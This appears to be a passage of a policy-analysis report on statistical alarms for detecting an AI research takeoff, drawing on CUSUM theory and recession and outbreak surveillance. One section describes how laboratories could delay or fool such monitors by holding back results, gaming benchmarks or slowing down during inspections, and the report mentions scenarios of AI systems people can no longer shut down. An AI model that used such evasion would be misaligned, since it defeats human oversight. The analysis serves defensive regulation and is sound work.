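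In **detection with isolation**, the monitor has to decide both that a change has happened and which of several possible changes it was. Igor Nikiforov gave the first theory of the worst-case delay for this task in 1995, and Lai extended it to dependent readings in 2000. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe Lai's rule, in which the monitor keeps a separate CUSUM total for each candidate cause. The monitor raises the alarm only when the highest total exceeds the second-highest by a set margin, and names the cause with the highest total.

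A capability index alone can't provide that margin. If AI labour, computing power and a new training method would each raise the pace from 1 to 2, their totals are identical every month, and no amount of waiting separates them. The monitor needs indicators that respond differently to the different causes, for example:

| Cause | Capability gains | AI share of research work | Research computing power |
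|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour | up | up | normal |
| More computing power | up | normal | up |
| New training method | up | normal | normal |

Suppose "up" means a rise as large as the noise, and the three indicators have independent errors. If AI labour is the cause, two indicators depart from normal and provide evidence of a change at 1 unit a month. Only one of them distinguishes AI labour from a new training method, so evidence about the cause accumulates at half that rate. By the simple logarithmic law, detecting the change would take 4.8 months, and ruling out a new training method would take 9.6 months. A sensible monitor would start an inspection once the change was clear and use the inspection to look for the cause.

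The table oversimplifies by assuming that only one cause acts at a time. The AI share of research could rise for years without affecting the pace, and AI researchers could discover the new training method. The same difficulty applies to METR's attribution of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. Experiments would help separate the causes more than further months of monitoring would. A laboratory could repeat a training run with last year's method and this year's computing power, or randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without AI help.

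Some changes are not worth an alarm, such as a new version of a benchmark that raises every score. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) studies how to detect one kind of change while ignoring another. When the size of either change is unknown, the paper's rule waits for a minimum number of readings before estimating that size, because fewer readings can't determine the estimate.

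A monitor with many indicators may also not know which of them an acceleration would affect. Adding up all the evidence works badly if only one responds, and separate totals work badly if all do. Cao and colleagues combine the two approaches by assuming that each indicator has some probability $p_0$ of being affected. If $\ell_j$ is the log-likelihood ratio for indicator $j$ since a possible change point, the combined evidence is

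$$\sum_j \log\bigl(1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{\ell_j}\bigr).$$

Suppose one of ten indicators has $\ell = 5$ and the other nine have $\ell = -1$. Plain addition gives −4, which looks like a normal regime. With $p_0 = 0.1$ the formula gives +2.2, because an unaffected indicator lowers the total by at most about 0.1.

### When the laboratory responds to the monitor

Unlike a worn aircraft engine, an AI laboratory knows it is being monitored, and it produces much of the data. It can choose which models to submit for testing, when to submit them and how to count the research done by AI. All the guarantees so far assume that the readings follow the same probability distribution whatever rule the monitor uses, and strategic reporting breaks that assumption.

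Even mild distortion can delay the alarm by many months. Suppose the pace has doubled to 2 units a month, but the laboratory holds back results so that its reports average 1.5. The CUSUM designed for a doubling then takes 17 months on average to raise the alarm instead of 6.4. If the reports average 1.25, it takes 40 months, and each report might look like ordinary bad luck. Moustakides proved that CUSUM is the best defence against an opponent who chooses when the change happens, but that proof does not cover one who changes the readings.

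Laboratories may also have reasons to exaggerate. A company that wants to impress customers can train its models towards the benchmarks in the index, which raises scores without improving research ability to match. The monitor could then raise a false alarm. If the practice was already common during the months used to estimate the normal pace, the estimate is too high and a real acceleration is harder to see. The direction of the bias depends on whether the company cares more about its customers or its regulator at the time, so no fixed correction will remove it. A better remedy is to use readings the laboratory can't choose, such as results from projects an inspector draws at random or from tests kept secret until they are used.

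The monitor's own actions can affect whether the change happens at all. Song and Fellouris (2017), in *Change Acceleration and Detection*, work out a formal version of this problem. A teacher picks a task for a student at each step and wants to know when the student has mastered a skill. The choice of task affects both how informative the answer is and how likely the student is to master the skill at that step. If $\Gamma_t$ is the odds that mastery has occurred by step $t$, $\Pi_t$ the chance that the chosen task brings it about, and $\Lambda_t$ the likelihood ratio of the answer, then

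$$\Gamma_t = (\Gamma_{t-1} + \Pi_t)\,\frac{\Lambda_t}{1 - \Pi_t}.$$

This is Shiryaev's update, except that the monthly chance of change depends on what the observer does. Song and Fellouris propose repeating one set of tasks until mastery looks likely, then switching to a second set to confirm it, and returning to the first if the answers count against mastery. Shiryaev's guarantee on the probability of a false alarm holds however the teacher chooses the tasks.

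The teacher wants the change to come soon, and the procedure minimises the total time until it has happened and been confirmed. A regulator worried about takeoff wants to delay it, so they can use the same update but need a different objective. If a limit on computing power cuts the monthly chance of acceleration from 2% to 0.5%, the regulator should put the chance of an acceleration within a year at 6% instead of 22% before looking at any readings. A regulator who kept using 2% would be too quick to escalate further.

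Song and Fellouris also assume that the observer knows, at least roughly, how each choice affects the change. Their student has no reason to hide a new skill. A company, however, might slow down when an inspection begins, or hurry to finish a training run before a halt. If it slows down, the readings return to normal and the alarm looks false, even though it was correct and the response worked. A regulator who then raises the threshold to avoid similar alarms will be slower to catch the next acceleration.

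## How a fast takeoff shortens the time for waiting

Shiryaev's rule penalizes every month of delay equally. In a takeoff, later months of delay would do more harm than earlier ones, and after some point an alarm may come too late to matter.

The **waiting window** is the time between the change point and the last moment at which escalation would still help. The **response lead time** is the time between the alarm and the moment the response takes effect. A government might need months to draft an order, send inspectors into a laboratory or reach an agreement with another country. The response helps only if it takes effect before the window closes:

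$$\text{detection delay} + \text{response lead time} \;\leq\; \text{waiting window}.$$

### Rising costs and deadlines

A takeoff can be modeled by letting the loss from delay grow exponentially. Suppose the first month of delay causes a loss of 1 unit and the monthly loss then doubles every seven months. A CUSUM set for one false alarm in ten years takes 6.4 months on average to detect a doubled pace. If every delay lasted exactly 6.4 months, the loss would be 8.9 units. The true average is about 10.8, because delays vary and long ones cause disproportionately more loss. If the monthly loss doubles every three and a half months, a delay of exactly 6.4 months causes a loss of 13 units, while the true average is 27. When losses grow like this, the occasional very long delay is a greater concern than the average one.

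The statistician H. V. Poor solved this version of the problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Sequential Detection with Phase-Distributed Change Time and Nonlinear Penalty* (2010) extends the solution to more complicated priors for the change point. The best rule is still to stop when a total reaches a threshold, but the total now gives more weight to the possibility that the acceleration began long ago, because another month of waiting would then do especially great harm. If the penalty for delay doubles every seven months, this amounts to adding about 0.1 to each month's log-likelihood ratio in the example, which lowers the neutral reading from 1.5 to 1.4.

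The harm from a late alarm can't grow exponentially for ever, because real harm is finite. If it did, and the monthly harm doubled every two and a half months or faster, the average harm from the CUSUM's delays would be infinite, even though about 98% of its alarms would come within 18 months. If the worst outcome is a point of no return, such as AI systems that people can no longer shut down, the harm is complete once that point has passed, and an alarm a month later is as useless as one a year later.

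That suggests a different criterion, the probability of detecting the change within the window. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky use it in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2023) for changes that end on their own or must be detected quickly. Contamination in a water supply is still worth detecting after it has stopped, but detecting a missile after it has hit its target is too late. They tested a CUSUM on a shift as large as the noise that lasted between 5 and 10 readings. The CUSUM detected 74% of the changes before they ended when the chance of a false alarm in any 10 readings was 10%, 37% when it was 1%, and 13% when it was 0.1%.

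In the example, making false alarms ten times as rare adds 4.6 months to the delay. A monitor willing to wait might accept that if there is no deadline, but if there is one, many of the later alarms will come after it and count as misses.

The best rule also changes when the window is short. George Moustakides proved in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) that the single-reading rule is optimal if an alarm counts only at the first reading after the change. For longer windows, Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, construct a rule that adds up evidence only for changes that began recently enough for an alarm to still count. They compared it with the older rules for a shift as large as the noise, a window of two readings and about one false alarm per 100 readings. At the worst of the change points they tried, their rule succeeded 19%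 of the time, the single-reading rule 18%, CUSUM 10% and Shiryaev-Roberts 2%. CUSUM is less likely to raise a quick alarm because it builds up evidence over several months, and here it has only two readings. Even the best of these rules missed about four changes in five in that worst case, so a monitor with a window this short needs better data or a longer window.

The criterion is crude. It scores an alarm on the last day of the window the same as one on the first, and it gives no credit for an alarm after the window closes, although a halt at that point might still limit the damage.

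### Faster takeoffs are easier to see

Suppose the window closes when AI has made 24 normal months of progress since the change point. The number is invented, but it makes the arithmetic easy. If progress runs at $a$ times its normal speed, the window lasts $24/a$ months. In the running example each accelerated month provides $(a-1)^2/2$ units of evidence on average, so the evidence available before the window closes is

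$$\frac{24}{a}\times\frac{(a-1)^2}{2} = 12\,\frac{(a-1)^2}{a}.$$

This rises with $a$. A faster takeoff leaves fewer months, but each is so abnormal that the total evidence still goes up. The table uses the CUSUM with one false alarm in ten years and a response that takes three months. In the last column, the company reports its monthly readings once a quarter and takes a month to compile the report. The change comes just after a quarter begins.

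| Speed after the change | Window | Evidence in the window | Average detection delay | Response in time, monthly readings | Response in time, quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 12 months | 6 | 6.4 months | 82% | 60% |
| 4 times normal | 6 months | 27 | 1.8 months | 99% | 0% |
| 8 times normal | 3 months | 74 | 1 month | 0% | 0% |

With monthly readings, a fourfold acceleration is the easiest of the three to handle because it shows up in a month or two, while there is still time to respond. At eight times normal speed, the first reading is conclusive, but the response takes as long as the whole window.

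Tajer and Heydari's theory is consistent with this. They prove that when false alarms are very rare, a simple threshold rule detects nearly every change if the window is longer than $\log\gamma/D$ by some fixed proportion. At a rate of one false alarm in ten years, $\log\gamma/D$ is 9.6 months at twice the normal speed, about one month at four times and six days at eight times. In a fast takeoff, the statistical difficulty almost disappears, and the remaining constraints are how often readings arrive, how long they take to reach the monitor, and how long the response takes.

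At eight times normal speed, quarterly reports are much too slow. Even if the company delivered its report on the last day of the quarter, the report could arrive just as the window closed. By the time a three-month response took effect, AI would have made 48 normal months of progress, twice the distance to the danger point.

The calculation assumes that the indicator keeps up with progress and that readings arrive every month. In simulations on a real capability index, the size of the acceleration hardly affects detection time, so a faster takeoff may speed up detection much less in practice than the calculation suggests.

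### Takeoffs that start slowly

If AI speeds up AI research, the pace would probably start near normal and compound rather than jump to eight times normal overnight. The table gives the window for four rates of compounding, with the danger point still at 24 normal months of progress. It also gives the month in which the expected evidence passes $\log 120$, the simple yardstick for one false alarm in ten years.

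| Pace doubles every | Window | Evidence is sufficient in | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 15.8 months | month 18 | none |
| 7 months | 12.3 months | month 11 | 1.3 months |
| 3.5 months | 8.8 months | month 6 | 2.8 months |
| 1.75 months | 5.9 months | month 4 | 1.9 months |

By the yardstick, none of these takeoffs leaves time for a three-month response. But the yardstick overstates the delay in detecting a sudden doubling by about three months, and if the error is similar here, a three-month response might fit in some of them. Even so, a pace that doubles every seven months gives much less early evidence than a sudden doubling does, with almost the same window.

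The slowest takeoff in the table reaches the danger point before the monitor has enough evidence. The pace at that point is only about 2.2 times normal, and for most of the window it was too close to normal to stand out. A faster takeoff is easier to detect, but most of its progress happens near the end. When the pace doubles every 3.5 months, more than half of the progress towards the danger point happens in the last three months.

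### A warning at twice the normal pace

The AI researcher Tom Davidson proposed a trigger for this situation in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which is labelled a rough research note. The trigger is AI that could triple the pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023, which the note classes as a dangerous capability. Software progress means getting more out of the same computing power. If a laboratory used to halve the computing power needed for a given result every 12 months, tripling the pace would mean halving it every four months.

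The early warning comes when software progress reaches twice its old pace. A laboratory would measure its progress every two months, and pause if it had made three years' worth in 18 months and AI was plausibly the cause. It would have to stay paused unless it already had strong protective measures in place. Three years' worth is a lot of progress to wait for, but Forethought chose it so that a lucky spell would be less likely to trigger a pause. If the laboratory is already confident that AI is the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough to trigger the pause.

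Forethought warns that the signal fails if progress accelerates very suddenly, because little time would then pass between a doubling and a tripling. Averaging over 18 months makes this worse, since if the pace triples overnight, the 18-month total doesn't reach three years' worth of progress until nine months later. The signal also fails in some gradual takeoffs. If the pace doubles every seven months, it passes three times normal after 11 months, but the 18-month warning comes after 14 and a half, when the pace is already above four times normal. The warning comes before the danger line of three times normal only if the pace takes more than about 14 months to double.

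The six-month version does much better, triggering just before the end of the tenth month in the same takeoff. That is about five weeks ahead of the danger line, though measuring every two months could use up those five weeks. The six-month version is also more likely to trigger by chance. With the noise in the running example, normal progress would almost never produce three years' worth in 18 months. It would produce one year's worth in six months more often, but still less than once every 20 years. The longer average therefore loses most of the warning time in return for protection that few regulators would need. A noisier indicator would strengthen the case for the longer average.

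Forethought proposes a second trigger for sudden accelerations: testing new models directly, for instance on ten AI research tasks. The test has to be easy enough that any AI system that could triple the pace would pass it.

### How long the window might be

The 24 normal months above are a placeholder, because nobody has measured how long the window is. Models of takeoff provide some guidance, but their estimates differ widely.

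In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a world where AI systems do all AI research but computing power stays fixed. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on $r$, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Each doubling in quality takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. With $r = 1.5$ and a first doubling of six months, the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. With $r = 0.7$, the second takes eight months and the third nearly eleven, and progress keeps slowing.

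Eth and Davidson estimate from past progress in several areas of computing that $r$ is probably above 1, and conclude that dramatically better AI could follow within months of full automation. They examine two bottlenecks: limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. Both would slow a takeoff, but neither would necessarily stop it, because past gains in efficiency have made experiments and training runs need less computing power. Long training runs would help a monitor by setting a minimum time between one generation of automated researchers and the next.

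Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, and works back to how much AI must be adding to research labour. If computing power and better software each contributed half of progress before, and computing power is still growing at the same rate, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better software in turn depends on both research labour and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or ninefold. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

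If acceleration on this scale compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by late 2027. METR compared the 12 months from October 2025 with the 12 months before. If the change point was in October 2025, a window that closes by November 2027 is about two years long, and more than half of it had passed when METR published its estimate. However, the extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding, and a temporary gain would also look like a single doubling.

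Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods to forecast when AI could replace a company's entire human research staff. Extrapolating researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI does gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to simulated histories in which AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. These dates range from three to about twenty months after November 2026, although all the methods start from much the same evidence. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so the model is weak evidence about how long the rest of the acceleration will take.

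Other estimates rest more on judgement. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will be transformed only as fast as people and organisations can change. A new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI finds it. They also say that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that its performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert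 reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Those tests show that the agents couldn't do good research by themselves, but AI could still speed up research a lot when people choose the problems and judge the results.

Slow adoption lengthens the window for some dangers but not others. Mass unemployment would come only after companies had reorganised around AI, so that window could last years. But a laboratory could lose control of a system it uses for its own research even if no hospital, court or ordinary company ever adopted it. A regulator worried about both dangers needs to estimate a window for each and should plan monitoring around the shorter one.

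### Acting when the window is too short

When the detection delay and the response lead time together exceed the window, a regulator can prepare the response in advance, escalate on a forecast, or lengthen the window.

Preparation shortens the lead time. GovAI recommends building the option to shut down high-stakes AI research experiments, developing tools to verify international agreements before anyone needs them, and writing emergency plans. Suppose the pace has doubled, the window is 12 months and the lead time is six months. A CUSUM with one false alarm in ten years then gives about a 60% chance of responding in time. Cutting the lead time to three months raises the chance to 82%. Lowering the threshold instead could give the same improvement, but the regulator would have to accept a false alarm every three years. At eight times normal speed, with monthly readings, no threshold helps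 unless the lead time is two months or less.

Preparation can make each false alarm more harmful, though not more frequent. Since a CUSUM false alarm clears in about half a year, a regulator that needs six months to organise a response could call off many mistaken responses before they did much damage. A halt that takes effect overnight starts doing damage at once. The fastest responses should therefore be easy to undo, such as suspending a few experiments.

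Escalating on a forecast lets the response begin before the change point. Forethought's test of new models works this way, and Cotra reads Anthropic's threshold as covering an acceleration the company expects as well as one it has observed. Forecasts can produce many false alarms even if they are fairly accurate. Suppose a test, run every quarter, gives a warning in 90% of the quarters just before an acceleration and in 5% of all others. If the monthly chance of acceleration is 2%, nearly half of the warnings are false. If it is 0.5%, about 80% are. For the CUSUM with one false alarm in ten years, about 30% and 60% of alarms were false at these same monthly chances.

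Nobody could check the 90%, either. A monitor can use years of normal data to estimate how often a rule gives false alarms, but there has never been a takeoff on which to test a forecast. Forecasts can also be wrong. Anyone who had relied on the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues would have had little reason to escalate that autumn. A forecast is better suited to triggering small steps, such as taking readings more often or rehearsing the response, than to triggering a halt.

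The remaining option is to lengthen the window. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The legislation Amodei outlined in November includes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

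Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland calls the assumptions generous. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities might gain less time, because a company could advance in many small steps.

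At eight times normal speed, a two-month wait extends the three-month window to five months, enough for one monthly reading and a three-month response. Quarterly reports that take a month to compile would still be too slow, since the report and the response could together take seven months. The wait also gives inspectors time to test each model before it helps build the next, which can improve the readings.

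Anthropic has said it will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even over six more generations of models, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 84 days.

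A permanent waiting period doesn't depend on an alarm, so a false alarm can't trigger it. However, it delays research after every significant advance, whether or not progress has accelerated. A regulator could reduce these delays by keeping the standard wait short and using a CUSUM to decide when to extend it. False alarms would then be possible, but each would add some weeks of waiting instead of causing a halt.

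Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, and wants a pause as soon as possible. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that AI can be built safely at a slower pace. In the terms used here, they disagree about the response lead time. If the response includes years of safety research and the window lasts months, any alarm after the change point will come too late, however good the indicators are. Waiting for evidence of acceleration then has no value, and a government has to use what it already knows to decide whether to slow development.

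## How such alarms have performed for recessions and disease outbreaks

Economists and health officials have run sequential alarms for decades on data that are noisy, late and often revised. They can later check each alarm against an accepted record of recessions or outbreaks, so their experience shows how such rules perform when the theorems' assumptions don't hold.

### Official dates that come late

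In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when each recession began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks at income, employment, spending, sales and industrial production, but follows no fixed formula. It waits to announce a date until it is confident that it won't have to make major changes to it.

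The NBER committee that dates US recessions does so in retrospect rather than monitoring for them in real time. Going by the dates in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*, it took three to eleven months to announce the start of each of the six recessions since 1980, and nearly seven on average. Recessions since 1945 have lasted only about ten months on average, and those that began in 1990 and 2020 had ended before the committee announced their start.

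### A model with two regimes

Chauvet and Piger (2005), in *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods*, tested formal rules that could date business cycles faster. One is a **regime-switching model**, which assumes that the economy is in one of two hidden regimes, expansion or recession, each with its own average growth rate. The model extracts the common movement in monthly employment, industrial production, personal income, and manufacturing and trade sales. From this it calculates the probability $p_n$ that the economy is in recession in month $n$.

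The calculation resembles Shiryaev's, except that the economy can also switch back. If $\rho$ is the monthly chance that an expansion ends and $q$ the monthly chance that a recession ends, the probability before the new reading is

$$\tilde p_n = (1-q)\,p_{n-1} + \rho\,(1-p_{n-1}),$$

and Bayes' rule then updates it with the reading. According to NBER, expansions since 1945 have averaged 64 months and recessions 10, which implies a $\rho$ of about 1.6% and a $q$ of about 10%.

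Chauvet and Piger ran their rules on the figures as first published, because nobody had the revised figures at the time. Both rules matched the committee's dates well and identified the ends of recessions considerably sooner than the committee did.

### The Sahm rule

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much simpler rule for when the government should automatically send people money at the start of a recession. The government would set up the administration beforehand and make the payments when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. Averaging over three months removes some of the noise, and comparing the rate with a recent low allows for slow changes in the normal level of unemployment.

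In *Has the Recession Started?*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) recalculated the rule's trigger dates from later data. The table shows these dates beside the ones Sahm found using the data available at the time. The NBER's list of announcements only goes back to 1979.

| First month of recession | Trigger, data of the time | Trigger, later data | Committee's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | March 1974 | June 1974 | – |
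| February 1980 | April 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | November 1981 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | November 1990 | October 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | June 2001 | June 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | February 2008 | December 2008 |

The average delay is 2.7 months with the data available at the time and 2.3 months with the later data. Because each month's unemployment rate comes out early the next month, the rule would have been one to seven months ahead of the committee.

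Evaluating a rule on revised data can misstate its delay in either direction. Revised data make the 2008 alarm look two months earlier than it would have come at the time, and the 1974 alarm three months later. Michaillat and Saez also date an alarm to the previous month if that month's reading was closer to the threshold, but this can move a date by only one month.

The rule is good at recognising recessions but doesn't predict them. The Dallas Fed (2024) found that in past recessions, half-point rises in unemployment coincided with slower economic growth or followed it.

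### Perfect records and how to get them

Michaillat and Saez count no false alarms from the Sahm rule between 1960 and 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) counts one, in November 1976, and says the rule also triggered in October 1969, before the next recession had begun. The counts probably differ because of rounding and revisions. Michaillat and Saez use unrounded unemployment rates and note that rounding makes the indicator more volatile, which matters most near the threshold.

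The lack of false alarms in those years is also weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because 0.5 is the lowest threshold that would have produced none. Outside that period, the rule gives false alarms in 1959, when the indicator reached 0.6 points, and in 1934, when it reached 4. A threshold above 4 would avoid the 1934 alarm but miss later recessions, such as that of 1990, when the indicator peaked at only 1.5. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the rule also does poorly in Japan, where it identifies only 4 of 11 recessions.

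Michaillat and Saez tried to improve on it by adding job vacancies, which usually fall when a recession begins. Their indicator is the smaller of the rise in the unemployment rate and the fall in the vacancy rate, so both have to move before it triggers. Random blips in the two series rarely coincide, which allowed Michaillat and Saez to lower the threshold to 0.3 percentage points. For recessions since 1960, this cut the average detection delay from 2.1 months to 0.8. The rule identified all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2022 without a false alarm.

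Anyone who tests enough indicators will find some with a perfect record. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) builds 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies and keeps only those that make no mistakes. If a coin toss decided each indicator's result for each of 15 recessions, about three indicators would get all 15 right. The real indicators are far more accurate than coin tosses, but selecting those with the best records still makes them look more accurate than they are. The paper therefore chooses among them by how well they perform on later data that was not used in the initial selection.

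### The alarm of 2024

In July 2024 the published unemployment rate rose to 4.3%. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows the indicator rising from 0.43 in June to 0.53 in July, past the threshold. Using unrounded rates, Michaillat and Saez calculated 0.49 for July, just below the threshold.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revisions to seasonally adjusted national household survey labor force series* (2025) later lowered the July rate to 4.2%. That revision alone would have reduced the indicator from 0.53 to 0.50, exactly the threshold. But the unrounded indicator reached 0.54 in August, so rounding alone does not explain the alarm.

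The rule that includes job vacancies had crossed its threshold that spring. Michaillat and Saez treated readings between 0.3 and 0.8 as uncertain and estimated a 48% probability that the economy was in recession in August. Including data from before 1960 lowered the upper limit to 0.6 and raised the probability to 80%.

By contrast, the regime-switching model in Chauvet and Piger's *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities* put the probability of a recession at 0.4% for July and August and 1% for September, in figures published that November.

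No recession followed the alarm. In August 2026 the NBER's most recent recession was still the one that began in 2020, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reported that the Sahm indicator stood at zero by mid-November. This was the rule's second false alarm since 1960, after one in 1976, and the rule detected nine recessions over the same period. It has averaged roughly one false alarm every 30 years with a delay of two or three months, which is a good record by the standards of the worked example. But two false alarms are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and data from the earlier years helped to set the threshold.

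Sahm doubted the signal at the time, with reason. The Congressional Research Service attributed about a third of the past year's rise in unemployment to people entering or re-entering the labour force, and noted that layoffs remained low. By contrast, Econbrowser (2024) found that when the rule triggered in the 2001 and 2008 recessions, most of the rise came from growth in the number of unemployed people and little from growth in the labour force.

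The rule with vacancies failed because vacancies had been falling from an extreme peak after the pandemic, so the vacancy half of the test was already met. The rule takes the smaller of its two indicators, so its August reading was just the rise in unemployment, 0.54 points. The vacancy data no longer filtered out false alarms, but the threshold was still at the lower level that only such a filter could justify.

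### When the data change after the alarm

In the summer of 2024, payroll figures seemed to contradict the Sahm rule because employers were still adding jobs. Sahm (2026), in *A Year With No Jobs*, argues that much of this disagreement came from the long lag in measuring employment. The payroll survey samples employers, and once a year statisticians correct it using records from nearly all of them. The correction published in February 2026 removed 898,000 jobs from the count for March 2025, and Sahm reports that total downward revisions exceeded one million by the end of 2025.

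The rule thus signalled a recession that did not occur, though it correctly indicated that the labour market was weakening. The regime-switching model correctly indicated no recession, but its data included payroll figures that later proved too high. A monitor who dismissed the unemployment signal because of the payroll figures would have relied on the less accurate series.

Revisions cause errors that CUSUM's guarantees don't cover. They can erase the readings that set off a false alarm, or reveal a real change months after a monitor could have used it. For AI, a capability index's estimates for old models may change as new benchmark results arrive, and a laboratory may change how it counts the research done by AI. To measure a rule's real error rates, a regulator should keep every reading as first published, as Chauvet and Piger did for the economy.

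### Counting cases of disease

Public health departments look for unusual rises in the number of people with a disease or a set of symptoms. The average number of cases changes with the seasons, so many departments compare each new count with a short recent baseline. *FluBreaks* describes three such rules from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, known as EARS. The simplest, C1, subtracts the average of the recent counts from the new one and divides by their standard deviation:

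$$C_1 = \frac{x_n - \text{recent average}}{\text{recent standard deviation}}.$$

In *FluBreaks* the baseline is the previous four or eight weeks. C2 leaves a one-week gap between the baseline and the current week, so that the first cases of an outbreak don't immediately raise the baseline. C3 combines the C2 scores of three successive weeks, so, somewhat like CUSUM, it takes some account of earlier weeks.

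A short baseline adapts quickly, but a lasting change soon becomes part of it. In the invented data on AI progress, C1 with a four-month baseline would score 1.98 in May, just under 2, the lowest alarm threshold that *FluBreaks* tried. By August the baseline contains three accelerated months and the score is down to 0.3, even though the CUSUM total is at its highest.

*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compares the EARS rules with a CUSUM designed for case counts, using past notifications of the mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. Two epidemiologists had identified the outbreaks from the records. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the CUSUM's median time to detection was generally longer than that of the EARS rules, but at 0.1% it was shorter. This fits the theory, in which CUSUM's advantage over rules that use only recent data grows as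 false alarms become rarer.

The study also found that the result depended on how delay was measured. Among the outbreaks that each rule detected, the seven rules did not differ significantly in speed. When the study counted a missed outbreak as a delay lasting the whole outbreak, the differences became significant. A rule that catches only the obvious cases can have a short average delay, so a delay figure means little without the share of changes detected.

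The share of alarms that signal a real outbreak can be low. *Early Detection of Meningitis Outbreaks* tested versions of CUSUM on three years of data from Hamadan Province in Iran, with 1,506 suspected cases. The most sensitive version had a sensitivity of 52%. Another version had the lowest false-alarm rate, 8%, which would produce about 29 false alarms a year if it applies to each ordinary day. For the version with the most informative alarms, an alarm was about five times as likely during an outbreak as at other times. If one day in 20 belonged to an outbreak, such an alarm would raise the probability of an outbreak from 5% to only about 21%.

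Longer historical records can help detect outbreaks sooner. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* added artificial outbreaks to simulated daily counts of respiratory infections. A forecasting model that had learned the seasonal pattern detected them sooner than EARS at any false-alarm rate below 10%, and its lead widened at rates below 2%. As the logarithmic law predicts, a small change in the false-alarm rate affected the delay most when false alarms were already rare.

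### Setting thresholds for AI with little history

Health departments also get their readings much faster than anyone monitoring AI progress. Hamadan had about 1.4 suspected meningitis cases a day. If cases occurred independently, a doubling of that rate would provide about 0.53 units of evidence a day, almost as much as the worked example provides in a month. A six-month delay for AI therefore corresponds to about six days for meningitis, and four months of daily case counts give as many readings as ten years of a monthly index.

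AI also has far fewer past episodes to test an alarm on than recessions do. The NBER lists 34 American recessions since 1857. Michaillat and Saez used 15 of them and could still only place the right threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 points. For AI, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 may be the only earlier break, and a single break can't show how often a rule would miss an acceleration. Borrowing a threshold from another laboratory is also risky, as the Sahm rule's results in Japan suggest.

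Economists also have independent data and an independent judge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes unemployment figures from a household survey on a fixed schedule, and the NBER's committee eventually decides whether a recession occurred. AI laboratories hold much of the data on their own acceleration, and no body has the authority to decide afterwards whether one occurred. Without such a judge, a company and its regulator could argue indefinitely over whether an alarm was false, and neither could use the alarm to improve the threshold. A law could reduce this problem by defining an acceleration and naming a judge before monitoring begins.

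Recessions and outbreaks end, so officials who miss the start of one can improve their rules before the next, but a regulator who misses the start of an AI takeoff may not get another chance.

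## How well capability indicators reveal an acceleration

AI capability has no natural unit, whereas economists can count unemployed people and health officials can count cases. Analysts have to build a measure of capability from test results, and how they build it affects whether and how soon an acceleration shows up.

### From benchmark scores to a capability index

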